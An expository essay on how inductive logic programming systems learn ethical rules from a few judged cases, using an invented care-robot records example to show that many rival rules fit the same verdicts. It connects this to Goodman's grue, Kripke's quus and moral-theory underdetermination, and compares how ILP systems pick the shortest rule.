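# Underdetermination of ethical rules by examples and the simplicity bias of rule learners

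## What a rule learner is given and what it returns

Some programs learn ethical rules from cases. A person describes a handful of situations and labels each with a verdict, such as "forbidden" or "permitted". The program then looks for a general rule that yields the same verdicts and applies it to situations nobody has judged. This research belongs to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that can tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Several machine ethics systems use inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning in which a program takes facts and examples written in logic and returns logical rules.

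Take an invented example, a robot in a care home that can pass patients' records to people who ask for them. Its supervisor has judged four occasions:

| Case | Who received the record | Patient's consent on file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | a relative | no | forbidden |
| c2 | a physician | yes | permitted |
| c3 | a neighbour | no | forbidden |
| c4 | a nurse | yes | permitted |

Each row is a judged case, which consists of a situation and a verdict on it. On the fifth occasion, a physician asks for the record of a patient who has not consented. The robot must use the four verdicts it has to decide whether to share the record or refuse.

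*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a similar robot, Hal, in a home where many residents are diabetic. A resident named Carla tells Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal has no rule for this and asks a human teacher, Robin. The learning task printed in the paper has six judged cases. Taking the insulin was unethical in three of them and not unethical in the other three, where Hal had a record that the resident was not diabetic. Two residents appear twice with opposite verdicts, and only Hal's records at the time differ between their two cases.

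### How to read a rule

A rule in logic programming has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The sign between them means "if":

```
forbidden(X) :- shares_record(X), not consent(X).
```

The conclusion is the head of the rule and the conditions are its body. Commas mean "and". The capital X is a variable, so the rule covers every case, not just the four in the table. The conclusion and each condition are literals. This rule has three, and people usually measure a rule's length by that count. In English, the rule is that an act is forbidden if it shares a patient's record and the robot cannot establish that the patient consented. If a program has several rules with the same head, any one of them is enough to establish the conclusion.

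The phrase "cannot establish" reflects what *not* means in a logic program. In ordinary logic, "not consent" would mean that the patient did not consent, but in a logic program it means only that consent does not follow from the given facts and rules. Logicians call this negation as failure, because a statement counts as false when the program fails to prove it. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives an example program in which a person is happy if it is sunny and not a weekday. If "sunny" is the only fact, it follows that the person is happy, but adding the fact that it is a weekday removes that conclusion. In a program without *not*, new information never removes a conclusion.

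For a robot this is more than a technicality, because it settles what the robot does when it lacks information. Here is the rule that Hal learned about insulin, with the names tidied:

```
unethical(take_insulin_from, P, T) :-
    person(P), time(T), not notdiabetic(P, T).
```

Taking insulin from person P at time T is unethical unless Hal has it on record that P is not diabetic at that time. If Hal has no information about P, the rule applies and Hal does not take the insulin. Dyoub and colleagues had Hal learn a second rule, for residents who want to leave their rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes an outing unethical if the resident is positive for the virus. A resident with no test result on file does not meet that condition, so Hal would help them leave. Hal lacks the relevant information in both cases, but it refuses in the first and helps in the second because the first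 task records "not diabetic" and the second records "positive". Verdicts in the records example work the same way, since an act that no rule forbids counts as permitted.

Much recent work in this area uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming built around this kind of negation. The meaning of such a program is its answer sets, each of which is, roughly, a collection of mutually consistent statements that the program's rules support. A program may have one answer set, several, or none. Having several is useful when a concept is vague. For example, *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) translates articles of the Italian Criminal Code into such rules. The line between snatch theft and robbery depends partly on how closely the stolen object clung to the victim's body, which no one can measure objectively, so the program produces a separate answer set for each level of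 closeness. Simple programs such as the care robot's have exactly one answer set, and a statement follows from the program if it is in that set.

The same work contains a good specimen of a rule with an exception:

```
theft_snatch(R, V) :- theft(R, V, C), res_violence(R, C),
                      not person_violence(R, V).
```

R is guilty of snatch theft against V if R stole an object C from V and used force on C, unless there was violence against V in person. With such violence, the offence is robbery. Dovier and colleagues wrote this rule by hand because the text of the Code is fixed. They use a learning program to extract the rules that judges seem to have followed in earlier decisions.

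### The learning task

An ILP task has a standard form, which Cropper and Dumančić set out. The program receives three things. The background knowledge, B, holds whatever the program may take for granted. For the records robot this includes the facts of each case, such as `consent(c2)`, and general rules, such as one making every physician a member of the clinical staff. The positive examples, E+, are statements that the learned rule should make true, and the negative examples, E−, are statements it should not make true:

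```
E+ = { forbidden(c1), forbidden(c3) }
E- = { forbidden(c2), forbidden(c4) }
```

The robot is learning what is forbidden, so its positive examples are the wrongful acts. The labels can mislead in ethics, where readers may take "positive" to mean "good".

The program then searches a hypothesis space, the collection of all rule sets it may consider, for a hypothesis H such that

- for every e in E+, B ∪ H ⊨ e
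- for every e in E−, B ∪ H ⊭ e

Here B ∪ H is the background knowledge and the hypothesis taken together, and ⊨ means "entails", meaning that the example follows from them. Textbooks call the first demand completeness and the second consistency. It is simpler to use one word for both and call a hypothesis consistent when it gives the taught verdict on every judged case.

Three candidate rules for the records robot show how the test works. The rule `forbidden(X) :- shares_record(X)` correctly makes c1 and c3 forbidden, but it also forbids c2 and c4, so it fails the second demand. The rule `forbidden(X) :- to_relative(X)` makes c1 forbidden but not c3, which involves a neighbour, so it fails the first. The consent rule gives the right verdict in all four cases, so a program could return it.

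It is easy to overlook how much a learned rule depends on background knowledge. Dyoub and colleagues describe how Hal later refuses to take a resident named Sara to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier. The learned rule only checks whether a person is positive at the time of the outing, so Hal also needs to know that a positive result stays in force for some days. The background knowledge printed with the task lists only times, persons and the name of the action, so whoever builds such a robot has to supply the rest.

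The hypothesis space also comes from the designer, usually through mode declarations. These are lines that list which literals may appear in the head of a rule and which in the body. A limit on the number of variables often goes with them. For the records robot they might read:

```
#modeh(forbidden(var(case))).
#modeb(shares_record(var(case))).
#modeb(to_relative(var(case))).
#modeb(not to_staff(var(case))).
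#modeb(not consent(var(case))).
#maxv(1).
```

The first line allows heads of the form `forbidden(X)`, the next four allow four kinds of condition, and the last limits each rule to one variable. Together the declarations fix the learner's vocabulary, meaning the predicates and rule forms it can use. The result cannot contain anything outside that vocabulary, however many cases the supervisor judges. For instance, all six of Hal's insulin cases record that the resident has insulin, but the declarations do not allow that fact as a condition, so the learned rule does not contain it.

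Even a small vocabulary generates a fair number of rules. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) prints the full rule space for a toy task about birds, with one possible head (the bird flies), two possible conditions (it has wings, it is a penguin) and one variable. The ILP system ILASP lists ten candidate rules for this task, including some with negated conditions, which it adds automatically. FastLAS, a related system that Mark Law and collaborators at Imperial College London built for larger tasks, allows a negated condition only if the designer declares it. A hypothesis can be any selection from the candidate rules, so ten rules make 1,024 possible hypotheses, counting the empty one. If the designer's declarations are too restrictive, no hypothesis fits and the program reports failure, but loosening them too much makes the search very long.

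Systems differ in how they get from input to output, but Hal's task is small enough to follow by hand. XHAIL, the system used for it, first collects the verdicts it must find a rule for, the three cases of unethical taking. For each case, it builds the most detailed rule that the facts and mode declarations support. The first rule is, in effect, that taking insulin from person 1 at time 1 is unethical if person 1 is a person, 1 is a time, and no record shows person 1 to be free of diabetes. XHAIL then replaces the particular person and time with variables. This makes the three rules identical, so the final search has only one rule to return.

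Real verdicts are rarely this consistent. Two supervisors may disagree, or one may make a mistake, and then no hypothesis in the space may fit every case. Cropper and Dumančić note that most systems therefore relax the strict requirement and look for a hypothesis that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. FastLAS lets the designer assign a penalty to a doubtful case, which counts against any hypothesis that leaves the case unexplained. The records robot's four cases contain no such conflict, so the strict requirement can remain.

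### Why researchers chose this method for ethics

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, make the fullest case for ILP. They argue that ethical training data are scarce and that ILP can generalise from a small number of examples because it also uses background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić go further and say that a single example is often enough. Hal managed with six. Needing so few examples is an advantage in ethics, where a competent person has to consider and judge the situation in each one.

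Their next reason is that people can read the result. A supervisor who sees Hal's insulin rule can check it, object to it, or strike out a condition, and the robot can cite the rule when it refuses a request. In support, Dyoub and colleagues cite a study by Stephen Muggleton and others in which participants could not work out a relational concept from the data themselves, but could apply the definition an ILP system had produced. Readability also lets a user see where a conclusion came from. The Italian legal tool marks every rule it has learned from past judgments, because earlier decisions do not become part of the legal code in Italy, and a lawyer needs to know whether an outcome rests on the statute or only on precedent. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, point out that one can trace each clause of a learned principle back to the cases behind it and cite those cases as justification.

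Most ethical rules hold by default but have exceptions. For example, a rule might forbid taking a resident's insulin unless the resident does not need it. Negation as failure expresses such exceptions directly. Without it, a learner would have to list all the ordinary circumstances one by one. In *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda give a standard example from outside ethics, in which a learner must conclude that sparrows fly and penguins do not. The rule "birds fly unless they are penguins" fits both cases, while "birds fly" is wrong about penguins.

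Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, wanted a program to learn when one duty, such as respecting a patient's wishes, yields to another, such as preventing harm. They did not know in advance how such priorities are structured, or even whether they are transitive (whether A must outrank C if A outranks B and B outranks C). They thought giving every duty a fixed weight would assume too much about this structure, while logical rules left it open. In more recent work along these lines, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards practical ethics for AI*, propose a framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience and illustrate it with medical cases.

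These are good reasons for wanting rules of this kind, but much weaker reasons for trusting a particular rule. The first is also a reason for doubt, since a learner that needs few examples has been given little that could prove its rule wrong. D'Asaro gives a very small example. A company's log contains two requests for access, one from a manager with high clearance, which was granted, and one from a staff member with low clearance, which was denied. FastLAS returns the rule that managers get access. The rule that people with high clearance get access fits the log equally well, but the two rules give different decisions when a staff member with high clearance makes a request.

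The care robot is in the same position. Its four cases fit the consent rule, but they also fit this one:

```
forbidden(X) :- shares_record(X), not to_staff(X).
```

The second rule forbids sharing a record unless the recipient belongs to the clinical staff. It and the first are rival rules, which are different hypotheses consistent with the same judged cases. If the physician asks for the record of a patient who has not consented, the first rule forbids sharing it and the second allows it. Each rule fits on one line, and a supervisor might well approve of either. At most one of them is the intended rule, the one the supervisor meant to teach, and the four verdicts are not enough to tell which.

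## Why a few judged cases fit many rules

The consent rule and the staff rule agree on the robot's four judged cases because consent was on file exactly when the recipient was a staff member. Many other rules also fit these cases, and we can count them by making the example slightly more formal.

Describe each request by three yes-or-no features. The feature `no_consent` holds when the patient has not agreed to the sharing, `outsider` holds when the recipient does not belong to the care team, and `sensitive` holds when the record contains something unusually private, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the four cases look like this:

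| Case | no_consent | outsider | sensitive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (relative) | 1 | 1 | 1 | forbidden |
| c2 (physician) | 0 | 0 | 1 | permitted |
| c3 (neighbour) | 1 | 1 | 0 | forbidden |
| c4 (nurse) | 0 | 0 | 0 | permitted |

Every situation here is an act of sharing a record, so the rules no longer need the condition `shares_record`. The robot also knows all three features of every request, which keeps negation as failure out of the picture for now. Four short hypotheses fit the table:

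```
"no_consent"   forbidden(X) :- no_consent(X).

"outsider"     forbidden(X) :- outsider(X).

"both"         forbidden(X) :- no_consent(X), outsider(X).

"either"       forbidden(X) :- no_consent(X).
               forbidden(X) :- outsider(X).
```

All four rules forbid c1 and c3, where both features hold, and permit c2 and c4, where neither does. A home could reasonably adopt any of them. One that cares most about patients' control over their own information might want "no_consent", while one that sees confidentiality as a duty of the care team might prefer "outsider". Under "both", staff can always consult a record and a patient can release it to anyone. "Either" would suit a strict home where staff need consent and outsiders have to apply to the manager, whatever the patient has signed.

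### Counting the rules that fit

Three yes-or-no features make eight possible situations, and the supervisor has judged four. In the other four, either a staff member asks without consent, for a sensitive record (1,0,1) or a routine one (1,0,0), or an outsider asks with consent, for a sensitive record (0,1,1) or a routine one (0,1,0). A rule can forbid or permit each of these and still fit the existing verdicts, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to complete the table, each a different rule.

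Of the sixteen rules, only the four above ignore sensitivity. The other twelve depend on it in at least one case. One of the twelve forbids sharing whenever at least two of the three features hold, which a reasonable person might defend. Another forbids sharing without consent, except that staff may see routine records. A third absurdly lets staff see a record without consent if it is sensitive but not if it is routine, yet this rule fits the four judged cases as well as any of the others.

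In general, if there are N possible situations and the supervisor has judged m different ones, the number of rules that fit is

```
2^(N − m)
```

Before any verdicts, the robot faces 2^8 = 256 rules. Each verdict on a new situation halves the number, and the fourth brings it down to 16. The word "new" matters. If a second nurse asks for a routine record with consent, the request has the same description as c4, and a verdict on it leaves the count at 16. A hundred more requests like c1 would do no better. (An opposite verdict on the same description would leave no rule at all, the conflict that penalties for doubtful cases are meant to handle.)

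The number of rules that fit grows very fast with extra features. If the robot also records whether the request comes in an emergency, there are sixteen situations, and four verdicts leave 2^12 = 4,096 rules. With ten features and twenty different judged cases, 2^1004 rules fit, a number with 303 digits. A designer who adds features so that the robot will not miss anything relevant also increases the number of wrong rules that fit the judged cases.

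The formula counts rules by their verdicts, so two differently worded rules that always agree count once. A program that searches through written rules may test many that give the same verdict on every case. It may also miss some combinations of verdicts, because its mode declarations don't allow any rule that would produce them.

Real requests do not come from a closed list of eight, or even of 1,024, and the difficulty gets worse without such a list. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) considers a learner that watches an endless sequence of observations and allows as a hypothesis any sequence that a computer program could generate. For any observations so far and any continuation that a program could generate, there is a hypothesis that reproduces the observations and then produces that continuation. This is because a finite record has a description, the continuation has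 one too, and joining them describes the whole sequence. For the robot, one such hypothesis is "give the four verdicts in the table, then forbid everything". Muhlstein adds that after any finite number of observations, the range of possible continuations is the same as it was at the start.

### The version space and its boundaries

Listing 4,096 rules one by one is tedious, and a list of rules whose length is a 303-digit number would be impossible to store. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell found a compact way to describe all the consistent hypotheses, and called the set a version space. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook section on the method, defines it as the part of the hypothesis space that is consistent with the examples.

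The description relies on ordering rules by generality. A rule is more general than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and perhaps more. So "either" is more general than "no_consent", which is more general than "both". "No_consent" and "outsider" are not comparable, because each forbids something the other permits.

Among the sixteen rules, "both" is the most specific, because it forbids only the two situations that the supervisor has forbidden. "Either" is the most general, because it forbids everything except the two situations that the supervisor has permitted. A rule is consistent with the cases exactly when it forbids everything that "both" forbids and nothing that "either" permits, so these two short hypotheses are enough to describe all sixteen.

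New verdicts move the boundaries. The most specific rule grows when the supervisor forbids something it permits, and the most general rule shrinks when she permits something it forbids. If the boundaries meet, a single rule is left. With all sixteen labellings available, they meet only when she has judged all eight situations, which leaves the robot nothing to predict.

### Why a learner without a bias cannot judge a new case

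The sixteen rules split evenly on every unjudged situation, so the robot can't use a majority among them as a reason to refuse the physician's request. Suppose the physician asks for a sensitive record without consent, which is one of the unjudged situations. Reversing any rule's verdict on that situation only gives another of the sixteen rules, because the change doesn't affect its fit with the judged cases. The sixteen rules therefore form eight pairs, with one rule in each pair forbidding the request and the other permitting it. The same reasoning gives an 8 to 8 split on each of the other three unjudged situations.

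More verdicts do not break the tie. Suppose the supervisor rules that a physician may not see a routine record without consent. Eight rules remain, and they split 4 to 4 on the sensitive record. Most people would think the sensitive record is an even clearer case for refusal, because they assume that sensitivity can only count against sharing. The learner does not make that assumption.

Mitchell (1980) drew the general conclusion that a learner that assumes nothing beyond its examples cannot generalize beyond them. Riddle (1999) writes in lecture notes that such a learner has "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". It can only look up old verdicts. It lacks a bias, which here means any ground, other than fit with the examples, for choosing one hypothesis over another. The term does not imply unfairness. Domain knowledge and a preference for simple rules can both serve as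 biases.

Some biases work by leaving hypotheses out. Suppose the robot's language allows only one rule, which applies when all its conditions hold. Then only three hypotheses fit the judged cases: "no_consent", "outsider" and "both". The rule can't include a condition about sensitivity, because c1 and c3 differ on it and are both forbidden. This learner could have worked out the verdict on c4 from c1, c2 and c3 alone, because the same three hypotheses fit those cases and all of them permit c4. An unbiased learner with those three cases would have 32 rules to consider, 16 that permit c4 and 16 that forbid it.

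The restriction rules out "either", so if that is the rule the home wants, no number of judged cases will lead the robot to it. Muhlstein makes the same point about probabilities. A learner that gives some hypotheses a probability of zero can never find out that it was wrong to exclude them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a gentler bias, a "soft preference", which keeps every hypothesis available and ranks some above others. ILP systems commonly combine both kinds of bias, neither of which comes from the judged cases. Mode declarations exclude some hypotheses, and a preference for short rules ranks the rest.

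Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that systems that never write down a logical rule have the same problem. They trained two copies of a small language model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for things associated with American culture. They then trained both copies on the same chat transcripts, in which the speaker prefers, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The transcripts fit either value, and they also fit a speaker whose preferences are only about cheese.

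The model given the affordability documents favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the cheese transcripts were identical, the difference must have come from the documents, which acted as a bias. How long such a bias lasts is less clear. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects of a different set of documents, some depicting misaligned AI, tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

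### Grue and quus

Philosophers noticed this difficulty before there were programs that learned rules. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two statements imply different colours for any emerald first examined after t.

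A rule of this kind for the robot would forbid sharing without consent until the end of 2030 and forbid sharing with consent after that. The robot's four cases all predate the change, so they fit the rule. Nobody would teach such a rule, but the reason is not in the four verdicts. Goodman (1984) held that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations among sentences, which makes grue a problem about the choice of predicates.

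Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies the puzzle about emeralds to arithmetic. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes a person who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person may always have meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer is 5. The person cannot point to an earlier decision about 68 + 57, because there was none. In a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function. How far the argument is Wittgenstein's own is disputed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke offered it only as the argument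 that had struck him.

In Goodman's puzzle, the emeralds have a definite colour, and the only difficulty is predicting it. Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks whether there was ever a fact about which function the person meant. The same doubt applies to the supervisor in the care home, who may not have had an intended rule for the robot to discover. Perhaps she never thought about a physician who asks without consent. Then it is hard to say what made it true, when she judged the four cases, that she meant "no_consent" and not "both".

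The obvious remedy is to ask her what she meant, and it is a good one in practice. She may say, "I meant that nobody sees a record without consent." That settles the physician's request but leaves open what to do when the patient is unconscious, when a daughter signed the form, or when the patient agreed two years ago and has since developed dementia. She also learned the word "consent" from a limited number of examples. Even without accepting Kripke's sceptic in full, one can think that, for some of these requests, she had no intention that a learner could recover.

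### When moral theories agree on every verdict

Each pair of rival rules so far gives different verdicts in at least one situation. The supervisor could therefore choose between "no_consent" and "outsider" by judging one more request, as long as the two rules differ on it. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), which studies how language models learn from examples in a prompt, calls an example "identifying" if it separates the rules in this way and "ambiguous" if it fits several of them. All four of the robot's cases are ambiguous between consent and team membership.

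Moral philosophy has a harder version of the problem, in which no example can tell the competing theories apart. Marius Baumann, in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025), asks what follows if two moral theories agree about which acts are right and wrong in every case but disagree about why. He borrows the idea from the philosophy of science, where conflicting theories can imply the same observations. In ethics, considered judgments about particular cases take the place of observations. Baumann is explicit that these theories would remain tied even if everyone agreed on the right verdict in every possible case, so the problem is not a shortage of evidence.

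This can happen because a moral theory is meant both to give the correct verdicts and to explain them, as *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, the opening part of the book, describes. Suppose the robot must not leak a patient's record even to stop two other people from leaking records. A Kantian might explain that the patient has a dignity that rules out using her in this way. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, seems committed to the opposite verdict, since one leak is better than two. But she can adjust her ranking of outcomes so that, relative to the robot, a leak by the robot itself is worse than two leaks by others. Her theory then forbids the leak too.

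Philosophers call this manoeuvre consequentializing. It builds every feature that the rival theory treats as morally relevant into the value of outcomes. Douglas Portmore, one of its main defenders, holds that for any plausible non-consequentialist theory, it yields a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts in every possible world. If he is right, no thought experiment can produce a case where the two theories give different verdicts.

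Critics find this too easy. Robert Nozick dismissed an early version as gimmicky, and Paul Hurley objects that the ranking of outcomes can become "an explanatory fifth wheel", because the other theory already provides the whole explanation. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a later chapter of the book, Baumann answers that somebody could have arrived at the same ranking independently, by adjusting judgments about right acts and about good outcomes until they cohered. But he concedes that such a simple and powerful recipe invites suspicion, and that worked-out examples would be more convincing.

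Baumann's best example is Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, which argues that the best versions of Kantian, consequentialist and contractualist ethics lead to the same principles. (Contractualists ask which principles people could agree on.) Many philosophers reject parts of Parfit's argument, and the usual textbook view is still that the traditions give different verdicts. Baumann does not commit to any one thesis about how far moral theories are underdetermined. It seems hard to deny that pairs of theories with matching verdicts can exist, but it is much less certain that the best theories form such a pair.

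The recipe also works in reverse, since a non-consequentialist can copy the verdicts of a consequentialist theory one by one. Baumann describes the crudest result as a shopping list of particular directives that has no application to future cases. The unbiased learner has the same limitation, because it can give verdicts only on cases it has already seen.

Another of his chapters, *Underdetermination in Science*, supplies terms that help distinguish the robot's problem from the philosophers'. Underdetermination is transient if future evidence could end it and permanent if no evidence could. In one of the chapter's examples of transient underdetermination, hungry chimpanzees beg from a trainer who faces them and ignore one who has turned away. They may understand that the trainer has to see them, or they may have learned only that trainers who face them hand out food. A better experiment might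 show which. The choice between "no_consent" and "outsider" is also transient, because more verdicts can settle it, but the choice between the Kantian and her consequentialist double is permanent.

That does not make the choice arbitrary, because evidence can support one theory more than another even when both imply it. Someone who believes that God made the earth in 4004 BC and planted old-looking fossils to deceive us can account for every fossil, but this does not make geologists doubt their own account. In ethics, consequentializers point to the appeal of the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Their opponents reply that a robot that ranked one leak of its own as worse than two leaks by others would be oddly preoccupied with its own record, and that the patient's dignity better explains the verdict. These arguments are about how to explain the verdicts,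 and more verdicts have no bearing on them.

A program that learns only from verdicts cannot distinguish the Kantian theory from the consequentialist one, so the two would count as a single rule among the sixteen. A robot built on either theory would share and withhold the same records, and would differ only in the reasons it gave, for example when explaining a decision to a disappointed relative.

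### Shared practice and natural properties

Hardly anyone is tempted to think in terms of grue or quus. Children learn to add from a few dozen sums, and new nurses who have watched a few requests for records mostly handle the next one as their colleagues would. So it is fair to object that the counting argument proves too much, since it makes learning look hopeless when people do it all the time.

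One explanation is shared practice, which is Wittgenstein's answer to the sceptic on Kripke's reading. Nothing in a person's past or private thoughts establishes that she means "plus", but we can properly say she does if her answers agree with those of the people around her. Another explanation is that some properties are natural. Green things resemble one another, whereas grue things share only a definition with a date in it, and sensible learners generalise from real resemblances. Either explanation would exclude the rule that changes in 2030. Shared practice would also exclude the rule that shows staff sensitive records and hides routine ones.

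An appeal to practice assumes that the learner already takes part in the practice, or that somebody has built the relevant habits into the learner. It also assumes that the practice covers the new case, but care homes may well differ over whether to share records with relatives who ask with the patient's consent. Finally, it assumes that the practice is sound. If every home in the district shares records too freely, the robot's agreement with them shows only that it has learned to do the same.

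The appeal to natural properties assumes that the morally relevant features are natural and that the designer has listed them. Consent may not be a natural property, because whether a signature counts as consent depends on law, the signer's competence and what the doctor explained, and valid consents probably do not all resemble one another the way green things do. If consent does qualify, membership of the care team surely does too, and the robot is still left with "no_consent", "outsider", "both" and "either". The appeal works best against rules that nobody would have proposed, and does little to separate rules that a sensible supervisor might hold.

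Muhlstein argues that people learn so well because they never start from nothing. Each new learner inherits some of the results of long learning through evolution, culture and science. A care robot inherits what its designers put into its vocabulary and its way of ranking the rules that fit the judged cases.

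## How rule learners settle on the shortest rule

All four short hypotheses about the care home fit the supervisor's verdicts, but a learning program returns only one. Most ILP systems choose the shortest. Cropper and Dumančić call this preference an Occamist bias, and say people usually justify it by claiming that the simplest consistent hypothesis is the most likely to be true. How a program finds a short rule is a separate question from whether short rules predict better, and "shortest" has more than one meaning.

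### Three ways to measure length

The system Metagol counts rules, ILASP counts literals, and Progol measures description length, which is the number of bits a hypothesis takes up in some agreed code. The first two counts already disagree about the robot:

| Hypothesis | Rules | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| "no_consent" | 1 | 2 |
| "outsider" | 1 | 2 |
| "both" | 1 | 3 |
| "either" | 2 | 4 |

If we count literals, "no_consent" and "outsider" tie for shortest. If we count rules, "both" ties with them, and under "both" a physician can open a record without the patient's consent. The two counts can also rank hypotheses in opposite orders. For example, two rules with one condition each have four literals in total, fewer than the five in a single rule with four conditions.

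Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, report a task on which two working systems gave different minimal answers. Their own learner minimises the number of rules, and they compared it with ILASP. In this task the letters a to f stand for statements. The learner had to add rules to three background rules so that a, b, d, e and f came out true together, while four other combinations did not. The results were:

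```
fewest rules:      a.    d.    b :- a.
fewest literals:   a.    d.    b.
```

A rule without conditions states a fact. Both programs have three rules, but the first has four literals and the second has three. They agree on everything in the task because a is true in both, and so b is too. If someone later removed a, b would no longer be true in the first program but would still be true in the second.

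Measuring length in bits takes into account factors that neither count includes. In *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) give shorter codes to predicates that are more common in the background knowledge. Suppose the robot's background knowledge holds 100 facts, of which sixty record that a recipient is an outsider, twenty that consent is missing, and twenty that a record is sensitive. Then `outsider` takes −log₂(60/100), or 0.7 bits, and `no_consent` takes 2.3. This part of the score would break the tie in favour of "outsider" just because more of the facts record outsiders.

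Other systems penalize more features of a rule. The system in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017) assigns a penalty of 2 to a negated condition and 1 to a plain one, and adds penalties for extra variables and invented predicates. The penalties also determine the order in which the program considers hypotheses.

### Building a hypothesis one rule at a time

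Progol and its descendant Aleph build a hypothesis one rule at a time. Aleph picks a positive example and constructs the most specific rule that covers it, called the bottom clause. It then searches the rules that are more general than the bottom clause and adds the one with the best score to its hypothesis. It removes the positive examples that the new rule covers and repeats the process with one that remains.

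Suppose Aleph starts with c1, the relative who asked for a sensitive record without consent. The bottom clause is

```
forbidden(X) :- no_consent(X), outsider(X), sensitive(X).
```

and every candidate is this rule with some or all of its conditions removed. Aleph begins with no conditions at all and tries shorter rules before longer ones. Its default score is the number of positive examples a rule covers minus the number of negative ones. Forbidding everything scores 2 − 2 = 0. The rule with `sensitive` alone covers c1 and c2, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. "No_consent", "outsider" and "both" each score 2. Length does not enter into this score, so the shorter rules have an advantage only because Aleph reaches them first. (Users can switch to one of a dozen other scores, and one of those rewards compression.) Any of the three rules also covers c3, so no positive example is left and the search ends.

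This method can go wrong when the answer needs several rules, because the best first rule may not belong to the shortest set. In another hypothetical home, the supervisor has forbidden three requests from staff without consent and three from outsiders with consent. Two of the three requests in each group came at night. Every request she permitted came by day, from staff, with consent. "Either" covers all six forbidden requests with four literals.

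If Aleph starts with one of the night-time requests, though, a rule against sharing at night covers four cases, while "no_consent" and "outsider" cover three each, so Aleph adds the night rule. One daytime request from each group remains, so it has to add "no_consent" and "outsider" as well. The result has six literals and stops a nurse from opening a record at night even when the patient has consented. If Aleph starts with a daytime request instead, it finds "either" from the same verdicts. Cropper and Dumančić give learning one rule at a time as a key reason why most systems cannot guarantee the smallest program.

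XHAIL, which learned Hal's insulin rule, starts from a set of most specific rules. For the records robot, this set would contain the bottom clause above for c1 and the same rule without `sensitive` for c3. The final search drops conditions and whole rules from the set. Unlike most systems that start from bottom clauses, XHAIL can learn several rules from one example. But the starting set limits how short its answer can be, and the survey lists XHAIL, like Progol and Aleph, as not guaranteeing an optimal result.

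### Proving that nothing shorter fits

Newer systems choose the whole hypothesis by solving one optimisation problem. The simplest of them is ASPAL, from 2011. It lists every rule that the mode declarations allow. An answer set solver then selects rules that together give the right verdict on every case and contain as few literals as possible.

The robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. With three possible conditions and no negation, there are eight rules, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to switch them on or off. The rule with no conditions and the rule with `sensitive` alone both forbid c2, so they must stay off. At least one of "no_consent", "outsider" and "both" must be on, because the other three rules apply only to sensitive records and don't forbid c3. That leaves 7 × 8 = 56 settings that fit. These produce only nine different sets of verdicts, because many switches make no difference.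 For instance, if "no_consent" is on, switching on "both" changes nothing. Two of the 56 settings tie for the fewest literals, with two each.

A solver that returns either of these has shown that nothing with fewer literals fits. ILASP offers the same guarantee for a much wider class of programs, but it also starts by computing every possible rule. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) identifies this as the remaining bottleneck. FastLAS avoids it by computing a much smaller set of rules that is certain to contain at least one best hypothesis. On the toy task about birds, ILASP lists ten candidate rules, while FastLAS kept one rule when D'Asaro gave it a single example.

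Popper, a system from 2021, tests smaller hypotheses first and uses each failure to rule out others. The rule with `sensitive` alone misses c3, and adding conditions to it can't fix that, so Popper skips every longer version of the rule. When a hypothesis passes, Popper has already eliminated all the smaller ones.

The guarantee covers only the declared hypothesis space and the chosen measure of length, and meeting it can take a lot of computing time. In tests by Hu and colleagues, ILASP finished all 100 of the small medical tasks, but only 5 of 100 tasks based on a plant's gene network, with a limit of ten minutes each, and none of 240 based on a larger network, with a limit of three minutes each. Their own learner solves a narrower problem, because its rules contain no variables. It finished all 440 tasks and is guaranteed to find the fewest rules.

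### When two rules are equally short

A proof of minimality cannot decide between "no_consent" and "outsider", because both have two literals and are correct solutions to the optimisation problem. Which one the program returns depends on its search. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their own algorithm, which replaces its best hypothesis only when it finds one with fewer rules. It therefore keeps the first of any equally small hypotheses it finds, and the order of the candidates is partly random. Hu and colleagues point out that the answer is minimal in any case.

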